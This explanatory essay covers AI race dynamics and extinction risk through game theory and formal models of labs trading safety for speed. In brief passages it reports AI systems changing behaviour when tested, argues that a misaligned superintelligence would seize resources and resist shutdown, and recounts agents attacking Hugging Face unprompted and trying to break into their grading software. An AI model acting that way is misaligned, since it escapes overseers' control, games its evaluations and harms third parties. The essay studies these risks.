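# The AI race and the risk of human extinction

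## What is an AI race, and how does human extinction come into it?

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states gain from reaching some level of AI capability before their rivals. The term usually refers to competition between the governments of the United States and China, and between frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many researchers, and some of the people who run those companies, think the competition makes a catastrophe for humanity more likely because developers in a hurry have less time to make their systems safe. Others agree that the technology is dangerous but conclude that the more responsible side should therefore reach advanced capabilities first.

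### A prize for coming first

Competition between businesses becomes a race when the order in which they finish decides who gets the reward. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe a technological race as a competition whose largest reward goes to the first company to develop the technology. The reward shrinks with each later place. A laboratory that applies for a patent a day after a rival may have nothing to sell, while a bakery that opens a year after the one across the street can still sell plenty of bread.

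An early lead in AI could work a little like that patent. The leader can keep its methods secret, retain customers who find switching inconvenient, and buy up chips, data and researchers before they become scarce. But the lead could also bring little advantage, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues cite economists who argue that latecomers often do better, so they limit their own argument to cases where coming first brings at least a moderate advantage. A race in this sense doesn't need a finishing line. Companies may try to stay ahead year after year, and the pressure to hurry remains while the gaps between them are small.

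A race to the bottom is a narrower process in which each competitor lowers its safety standards because the others do or might. If one company cuts its testing to ship sooner, its rivals become less likely to come first, so they cut their testing too. The companies end up in roughly the same competitive positions, but with riskier products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), hopes instead for a race to the top, in which developers compete on safety and raise one another's standards.

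Competition can hurt the competitors and still benefit the public, as when a price war ruins profits but leaves customers better off. Cutting safety is different because it creates externalities, which are costs that an actor imposes on others and leaves out of its own decisions. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault, the people at risk included pedestrians as well as customers. Drug companies also gain from speed, yet they rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators, courts and buyers make an unsafe drug very expensive for its maker. Grey and Segerie (2025) found in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI developers faced few such pressures. Human extinction is the extreme case of an externality. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it gives too little weight to the worst outcomes even if its managers estimate the odds correctly.

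Politicians and headline writers often call the AI race an arms race. In an arms race, states build weapons to match or outdo one another, as they did with battleships in the late nineteenth century and nuclear missiles in the 1950s and 1960s. James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, objects that AI is a software tool, that dozens of private firms build it for profit, and that revenue and market share are the best guide to who is ahead. He seems right about the word for most of the industry, though two states building drones that kill without human confirmation are in an arms race. His objection does less to ease the worry behind the phrase. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way spies count planes or missiles, which makes it easier for two governments to misjudge the balance of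 power between them.

Companies and states also race for different things, often at the same time. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes several overlapping races among firms, states and researchers, each with their own incentives. A company wants customers, investors and talent. A government wants security and influence, and it can speed up its companies or slow them down. In the simulation games behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), some races ran only between companies, some between companies backed by states, and some directly between states. Races between companies alone appeared especially when governments ignored the risks and let companies act freely. The most important difference here is that a government can pass a law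 that binds every company on its territory, while no higher authority can bind governments.

### What the racers are after

In most accounts, the goal of the race is either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Definitions vary slightly (Abraham and colleagues include military tasks in their definition of AGI; Rendall and colleagues use the most competent humans as the standard), but the differences don't matter here.

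The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, since an AI that can do AI research can help build its successor. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this loop had been speeding up progress across the industry since roughly that summer. If the loop ran fast enough, the first developer to reach superintelligence might gain a lead so large that it could dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The developer might, for instance, cripple an opponent's military command with cyberattacks, or improve its AI so quickly that no other laboratory ever caught up.

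*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) lists two conditions for superintelligence to give a state such a military advantage. The leap in capability must be sudden, because rivals can match or disrupt a gradual one. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because nobody dominates a country that can still credibly threaten to retaliate. The technology analyst Dan Wang doubts that any lead would last. He observes, in a passage quoted by Sam Roggeveen in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, that Chinese laboratories trail American ones, but not by years, and that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. Roggeveen replies that the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, whereas coming second or third during the Cold War made a less obvious difference. Both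 comparisons are fair, and which one applies depends on how sudden the leap would be, which nobody knows. There would still be a race if the advantage were smaller, and Askell and colleagues note that their concerns apply to an extreme lead that falls short of world domination.

### From hurry to extinction

The risk of extinction comes from the problem of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than programming in their aims line by line, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. Systems with very different aims can also behave equally well in training but differently afterwards. Rendall and colleagues add that the most advanced systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour in response, so a good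 test result is weaker evidence that a system is aligned.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions they do not want. A superintelligence might cause this without malice, the argument goes, because almost any aim is easier to reach with more money, energy and computers, and very hard to reach after a shutdown. A superintelligence with the wrong aim would therefore have reason to take resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants in a valley that engineers with nothing against ants want to flood for a hydroelectric dam.

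Even a developer with no competitors could get alignment wrong, but racing leaves developers less time and makes them less cautious. Rendall and colleagues expect it to shorten the time available for alignment research, draw money and staff away from that research, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety. Building AGI carelessly is also faster than building it carefully, so the least cautious developer may well build it first. Competition also matters because, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or legally required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

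The early steps of this story have already happened in mild form. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. They also tried to break into the software that graded their work. Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic and admits to similar but less severe incidents there, concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The fear is that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do much more harm.

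The later steps remain conjecture, and specialists disagree about them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of outright extinction are often around 5 per cent. It also cites survey data covering more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance of a disaster of the gravest kind, such as a permanent loss of human control. These are opinions about something that has never happened, but they show that concern about the risk is not confined to a fringe.

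An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, such as an irreversible loss of control to AI. Grey and Segerie limit the term to catastrophes from which humanity can never recover, and they include a dictatorship that no one can ever remove. The Black Death killed a third of Europe but was not an existential catastrophe, because Europe recovered.

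A race could do terrible harm even without misaligned AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed state might attack a rival's data centres and chip factories if it expected the rival to gain a decisive advantage, hoping to keep the war limited. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower starting a nuclear war over computer research while superintelligence is still theoretical, but they think the temptation would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

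### One choice, two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two explanations for why anyone would join such a dangerous race. The two differ in a single number. Both involve two labs, each of which can work carefully but slowly, or quickly but less safely. In the tables below, Lab A's result comes first, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are invented for illustration.

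| Prisoner's dilemma | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If Lab B is fast, Lab A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. Lab A does better by being fast in either case. The same is true for Lab B, so both labs race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. This outcome is the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

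Now suppose a lab that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the added danger to itself offsets most of the prize's value.

| Stag hunt | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Lab A fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is called the stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Some writers on AI call it a trust dilemma. If Lab B is careful, Lab A now prefers to be careful too, because it gets 3 rather than 2. If Lab B is fast, Lab A still prefers to be fast, because it gets 1 rather than 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both labs are careful and one where both are fast, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

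Trust does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because Lab A does better by racing even if it is certain that Lab B will be careful. A penalty would change that. If any lab that races loses 2 points, racing against a careful rival gets it 2 points, compared with 3 for being careful, and racing against a fast rival gets it minus 1, compared with 0. Being careful is then the better choice in both cases, as it would be with any penalty above 1 point. But somebody has to detect the racing and impose the penalty whether or not the lab agrees. A government can do that to companies, but companies cannot easily do it to each other, and even trying carries legal risks. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes worries inside the labs that a joint safety effort by competitors would attract antitrust regulators.

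In the stag hunt, each lab will choose to be careful without being forced, as long as it thinks the other is likely enough to be careful too. Let *p* be Lab A's estimate of the chance that Lab B is careful. With the payoffs in the table, being careful has an expected payoff of 3*p* and being fast has one of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so being careful is the better choice when *p* is above one half. The labs therefore need evidence about each other. Katzke and Futerman suggest that states could get such evidence from outside auditors, whistleblowers and observation of large data centres, which are hard to hide.

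They also argue that even very imperfect checks could be enough, because each side needs less trust as racing together becomes worse compared with holding back together. The table partly supports this. If the payoff for mutual haste falls from 1 to 0.5, Lab A needs to see only a one-in-three chance that Lab B is careful. But this assumes that the payoff for a lab that is careful alone stays at 0. If a rival's haste endangers the careful lab too, as it would with extinction at stake, that payoff also falls. If it falls to minus 0.5, the chance Lab A needs to see is one half again.

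The right table for the real race depends on whether racing against a careful rival is worth the danger. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives a simple example in which winning counts as plus 1 and catastrophe as minus 9. If a lab or country builds superintelligence alone, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, its expected payoff is 0.9 minus 0.9, or zero, the same as if no one had built it. At any higher risk, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt.

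Researchers disagree about which game describes the AI race. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration until countries share an understanding of the risks and design ways to coordinate. Katzke and Futerman see a stag hunt between states, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The ambiguity predates AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts how the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which one state's arms make its neighbours arm too, as either game. Much of the disagreement is about what the players believe, and their beliefs can differ. One player who thinks the danger slight is enough to make both race. If Lab A thinks the danger slight, the first table describes its payoffs, and if Lab B thinks it grave, the second describes Lab B's. Lab A races whatever Lab B does. Lab B knows this and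 races too, because it prefers 1 to 0.

### Three claims in one word

People also use the word "race" to make three separate claims about where the danger lies, and they conflate these claims in public debate. One, the danger-of-racing framing, is that racing itself endangers humanity. Rendall and colleagues ended their October 2026 article with this claim, warning of a future in which "AI itself wins the race, and all humanity loses". Their remedy is for rivals to cooperate.

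Another claim is that research to make AI safe is in a race with research to make it more capable. This race would continue even if there were only one developer. Amodei argued in September 2026 for slowing capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". This is called pacing, which means deliberately advancing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can catch up.

Some people see a rival's victory in the AI race as the catastrophe to prevent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of superintelligence in June 2024 that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

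People with these different concerns would judge the same pause differently. Suppose a leading American lab stops training new models for six months. For someone worried about racing, the pause's value depends on whether other labs join it, since otherwise they will keep competing. For someone worried about time, it depends on what safety researchers do with the six months. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that year were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Someone who fears a Chinese victory would see the pause as six months lost to China.

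These concerns lead to different policies. People who fear racing favour treaties, inspections and rules that bind all competitors at once. Those concerned about time favour funding alignment research, using outside evaluators, and sharing safety results even with adversaries, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Those who fear losing favour lighter regulation at home and limits on the chips a rival can buy. Some measures address one concern but worsen another. For example, a chip embargo might slow a rival down but also convince its leaders that they are in a race.

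The decision to race depends on how bad leaders think each outcome would be. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build themselves, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, building looks like the smaller risk. If they instead think extinction is worse, and that a Chinese system would be just as likely to escape control, the same forecasts favour holding back once they count extinction as more than two and a quarter times as bad as defeat. Defeat seems closer to extinction for anyone who expects the rival's rule to last for ever, because a dictatorship that no one can remove would itself be an existential catastrophe.

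Amodei holds all three views, and they don't contradict each other. In the September essay, he blames commercial competition for making the risks worse, asks for time so that safety work can keep up, and warns that refusing to build AI may simply hand it to authoritarian powers. His plan is meant to address all these concerns. Anthropic voluntarily admits outside evaluators, companies in democracies then agree on common standards and a limit on the rate of progress, and their governments try to bring in authoritarian states as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei says this would allow more time without the United States losing its lead. That is easiest to believe while the lead is comfortable. If it shrank to a few months, someone would have to decide whether to put more safety work or staying ahead of China first.

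In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point about the race to the bottom and asks who should be in charge of slowing it. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that slowed every company equally would tend to leave the leader in front. Anthropic's stake in such a limit is a good reason for someone else to set it, but it doesn't affect whether racing is dangerous.

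## Why would competition make developers less careful?

A developer that spends longer on testing risks losing ground to its rivals, while much of the harm from too little testing falls on people outside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, adds that such harm can be diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace, which weakens a company's reasons to prevent it.

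This reasoning explains why competition would make developers less careful, but not how much less careful. The two-lab games in the previous section don't show this either, because each lab could only be careful or fast. Several researchers have built models in which developers choose how careful to be, and the danger depends on the size of the prize, the number of rivals and what the rivals know about one another.

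### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that later work on AI races often returns to. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and picks a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution lowers its score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

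A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins. As *e* rises to 1, it comes to consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is how some politicians talk about the race with China.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that Lab A leads Lab B by an amount *d*. If Lab A picks safety *s*, Lab B can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *d*. Lab B therefore compares two options:

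- If it undercuts Lab A and wins, its AI works with a probability of at most *s* − *d*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *d*.
- If it lets Lab A win, Lab A's AI works with probability *s* and Lab B then gets 1 − *e*, so losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*).

Lab B holds back as long as *s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. Lab A's payoff from winning is *s*, so it wants to be as safe as it can without losing. It picks a safety level of *d*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

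With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, Lab A's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Lab B could win only by dropping its safety to zero, which would guarantee disaster. If the enmity is 0.5, Lab A's safety rises to 0.4. Lab B could now win with a safety level of almost 0.2, but letting Lab A win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to it, so it has no reason to try. The chance of disaster is still 60 per cent. If the two labs are level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain, however capable they are.

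Armstrong and colleagues then draw each team's capability at random between zero and some maximum. A high maximum means skill matters more than skipping precautions, and this always makes the race safer. The table below gives the chance of disaster when the maximum is 2, calculated from their formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
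|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the danger, and, more surprisingly, so does more information. A team that knows nothing about its position has little reason to cut safety, because a small cut improves its chance of winning only slightly and adds risk in all the cases where it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk, so when teams know only their own capabilities, the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. When every capability is public, the danger comes from races in which the top two teams are close, which happens more often.

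The pattern has exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. And when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner among many teams is unlikely to be one of the weak ones that skimped on safety.

The older model's finding that public information makes the race more dangerous, which would be an argument against having outside auditors report how far each lab has got, rests on two strong assumptions, according to a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The model assumes that the slightest lead decides the race and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When luck played a larger part, public information usually made the race safer than private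 information did, because teams that discovered a wide gap competed less and teams with a narrow gap had less to gain from cutting corners. When the losers' systems could cause harm too, the race became more dangerous, because losers tend to be the teams that skimped on safety, and because each team relied on the others' precautions.

Their historical example is the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and urged the American government to wait for more calculations. The government went ahead, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. The uninformed teams in the older model still know the range of capabilities they might face, so they are calmer than a government that does not know the range and assumes the worst about its rival.

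The connection between close races and danger seems better supported. Emery and colleagues also found more risk when capabilities varied less and when enmity was higher. So a lab with a comfortable lead has room to be careful, which is one reason some people want the most cautious lab to be well ahead. In the model, though, any leader with the same lead and the same enmity would choose the same level of safety, regardless of temperament.

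### Racing for a prize nobody would build alone

Companies have limited money and computing power, and whatever they use for speed they cannot use for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) builds its model around this trade-off. In the model, speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe but delays AGI.

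In one analysis, dividing the same total resources among more firms makes the industry faster and makes AGI more dangerous when it comes. A simplified case, in which a firm's chance of coming first equals its share of the industry's total speed, helps explain why. A firm with no rivals comes first however slowly it moves. With one equal rival, going 1 per cent faster improves its chance of winning by about 0.5 per cent, and with nine equal rivals by about 0.9 per cent. The reward for moving resources from safety to speed therefore grows with the number of rivals, while the added danger falls on everyone.

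Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets they still race, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them once the risk of doom is counted.

Some invented numbers show how competition can lead firms to race to build AGI even if none of them would build it alone. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, a catastrophe means a loss of 200 for every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent. A firm on its own would expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 from building AGI and 0 from not building it, so it wouldn't build it. Now suppose four other firms are already racing. If a fifth firm stays out, it still faces the same chance of catastrophe and expects −80. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it expects 0.2 × 60 − 80 = −68. It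 therefore joins, and since every firm can reason the same way, all five race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Dziuda works, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The size of the catastrophe does not affect this choice. If the loss is 2,000 instead of 200, the fifth firm expects −800 from staying out and −788 from joining, so joining is still better by 12. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result from real options theory, a method for valuing the ability to delay an irreversible decision. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rivals rush to deploy AGI despite a negative expected value, and finds that greater catastrophic risk makes the region larger.

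The arithmetic above assumes that the fifth firm adds nothing to the danger. If its entry makes a catastrophe more likely, the firm harms itself as well as others. If it would lose 200 in a catastrophe, it still gains by joining unless its entry raises the chance of catastrophe from 40 per cent to more than about 45 per cent. If it would lose 2,000, an increase of 0.6 percentage points is enough to make joining not worthwhile. "They will build it anyway" is therefore a much better excuse for a small latecomer than for one of three leading labs, whose pace affects how fast and how dangerous the whole race is.

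In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the critical market size. Above that size, more resources make AGI more dangerous. Below it, they can make AGI safer because firms spend part of the extra on safety. A tax on computing power could therefore backfire if only a few firms were racing. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The researchers also see merit in a cautious, publicly funded AGI project, which could encourage private firms to slow down.

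A firm can sometimes benefit from committing to go slower if its rivals believe the commitment, because they should then slow down too. According to UChicago Harris, the model also offers an explanation for why executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety. As the previous section noted, Karpf suspects that a common limit would suit Anthropic because it would keep the company in the lead. A company can have both motives, and its support for a rule is weak evidence of either.

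### Two reasons to hurry

A lab might speed up because it wants to beat the others, or because it ignores part of the danger it creates for them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates and quantifies these two reasons. Its model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Three labs each divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Safety gets a fixed 5 per cent, and each lab decides how much of the rest to spend on capability. More capability research shortens the takeoff and leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

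The hazard is the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. In Gan's model, a lab that speeds up raises the hazard for all three labs but counts only its own third of the expected loss. Gan calls this the hazard externality, and it would exist even if the labs had no interest in beating one another. Competition gives labs another reason to speed up, because arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a large commercial prize. In Gan's baseline, a lab with a one-year lead over two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level.

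Gan compares the motives by asking how large the benefit of another month of delay must be before a lab accepts it. The benefit is roughly the percentage by which the extra month would raise the chance of surviving the takeoff if all the labs delayed.

- Under a common rule that sets one pace for all three labs, the only cost of a month's delay is that the rewards come a month later. Gan puts that cost at 0.25 per cent, so a month is worth taking if it improves the chance of survival by more than 0.25 per cent.
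- If each lab decides for itself and a lottery awards the prize, each lab counts a third of the benefit but bears its own full cost of waiting. The benefit must now reach 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 per cent.
- If speed also affects who wins the prize, each month of delay costs a lab some of its chance of winning. This adds another 7.5 percentage points, and the benefit must reach about 8.3 per cent.

The requirement for a racing lab is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly loss from waiting, *κ* measures how strongly a head start affects the contest, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With Gan's values, that is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25. If the chance of survival were 25 per cent, a racing lab would delay its own work by a month only if the same delay by all three labs would raise that chance to about 27 per cent. Under a common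 rule, an increase to 25.1 per cent would be more than enough.

Gan then works out what the labs would do.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
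| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the table maximises the labs' joint profits and gives no weight to anyone else's survival. By Gan's formula, the three labs together can expect about 79 per cent of the full value of success under the rule and about 24 per cent if they race. When they race, each does what is best for itself and ends up poorer, like the two labs in the prisoner's dilemma.

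Research at 0.06 per cent of computing power is close to a halt. The labs still finish in 69 months because Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A rule that caps the extra delay at a year seems more realistic, but it leaves the chance of catastrophe at nearly one in two.

How much of the risk in the table is due to the contest depends on which motive Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab instead starts by counting the full harm from its own research but still competes for the prize, the chance falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the contest after that closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. The order matters because the motives multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the harm gives three times as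 much relative weight to every reason for hurrying, including the prize.

### Publication, restraint and audits

Both motives depend on a lab's gains being private, so Gan considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs equally, raising the danger and bringing the rewards closer in the same proportion for each. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to.

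This is compatible with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which evenly matched teams take no precautions at all, because the two models make different assumptions. Armstrong's teams can break a tie by skimping on safety, whereas in Gan's ideal case no lab can get ahead, because the others immediately have whatever it discovers. In practice, labs could delay publication or keep their best work private, which would restore some of the competition. Foreign rivals could also read the findings. Gan's model leaves them out, but they are the main reason many American officials would object to publishing.

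One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent of its computing power, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. The common rule reduces the chance about four times as much. If one lab slows down only slightly, its rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of what a company stands to gain. If the prize were smaller than Gan assumes, they would speed up. A voluntary pledge by all three labs to go slowly would not last, because each would gain by breaking it.

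Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which AI companies accept safety audits but no limit on their speed. In the model, the accord doesn't change the pace of the race, because it doesn't reduce a lab's reward for going faster. Audits could reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work, but the labs would offset some of the benefit by doing more capability research. If every lab had to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent, the labs would raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, taking computing power from their customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 per cent.

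Better safety research also loses some of its benefit because labs respond by speeding up. In Gan's model, making that research 25 per cent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept to their old pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. That reduction is still worth having, as is the larger one from extra safety spending. Gan's conclusion about the accord concerns its effect on speed, and the model does not measure how well the audits would work.

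### What Gan puts in and what comes out

The first row of the table is mostly assumption. Gan takes the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes an 18-month takeoff, three labs and a prize worth half of what the labs stand to gain. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share. The model calculates how the result would change with a common rule, fewer labs or no contest, but because the 75 per cent is an input, it gives no independent reason to believe that racing is that likely to end in catastrophe.

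Another important input is the benefit of delay. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing, would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. This estimate also comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it as a judgment about a different kind of slowdown. Anyone who thinks researchers can learn little about dangerous systems before those systems exist will expect less from a pause, and therefore from the common rule.

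Gan also tries a case with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. The common rule still lowers the risk, to 3.8 per cent, but the reduction is 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the baseline. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap in the baseline and 44 per cent in this milder case, where the hazard externality accounts for the larger share.

The calibration fails for some inputs. If the takeoff would last less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes it rational for all three labs to spend exactly half their computing power on capability research. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spent half would do better by slowing almost to a stop or by going at full speed. The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because what the labs lose by waiting and the hazard externality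 would then push them past 50 per cent even without a prize for coming first.

That second limit matters because, as Gan notes, surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. The figure in the model should be higher, since the surveys cover AI in general rather than a takeoff at full speed. But anyone who thought the survey figure applied would have to reject Gan's account of why labs race and conclude that competition is the less important motive.

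### Where the models part company

In all three models, developers compete for a prize for coming first, being careful slows a developer down, and a disaster also harms those who were careful. The developers need not be reckless or ignorant. They understand the danger and still accept more of it than they would if they could decide together. Having as much to lose as everyone else doesn't ensure that a company will take enough care, because each company controls only part of the risk.

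Without a prize for coming first, competition can make developers more cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies may also wait too long to deploy, because each would rather let a rival experiment and learn from the results. In the paper's model, a race to the bottom occurs when the advantage of moving first leads companies to deploy too early, and this becomes more likely as their technologies grow more alike. Today's leading labs use similar methods, so the finding about delay is less reassuring than it first appears.

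The claim that more rivals mean more danger holds up fairly well, although researchers model added rivals differently. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, while Gan gives each new lab its own computing power. In Gan's main version, the total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds danger, the labs may race less hard in response, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. This doesn't mean that everyone should merge. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but their model leaves out what a single unchallenged team might do with its AI.

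It is less clear what a lab should do if it wants to act alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a lab credibly commits to going slowly. In Gan's baseline, rivals do slow down, but too little to achieve nearly as much as a common rule would, and a smaller prize could make them speed up. A credible commitment is also harder to make than either result suggests, because a lab that has promised to go slowly still gains by secretly going faster.

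The sharpest disagreement is about whether greater danger makes rivals more careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, greater danger makes them rush in more situations. But in Armstrong's and Gan's models, developers choose once and stick to their choice, whereas real labs can watch one another and change course every month. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that when rivals can respond to each other over time, a high enough risk of disaster can rule out perpetual racing.

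## When would rivals slow down of their own accord?

The risk of a disaster that would destroy every racer gives each of them a selfish reason to hold back. Whether that reason outweighs the gain from going faster depends mostly on how large the danger is and on what each racer expects the others to do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two firms that care only about their own profits would hold back.

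### A safety threshold that keeps rising

Each firm in the model chooses how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing at full speed), and can change its speed at any moment. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, which raises the safety threshold, the highest level of capability that carries no danger. Once the more advanced firm passes this threshold, a disaster becomes possible, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, exactly along the threshold.

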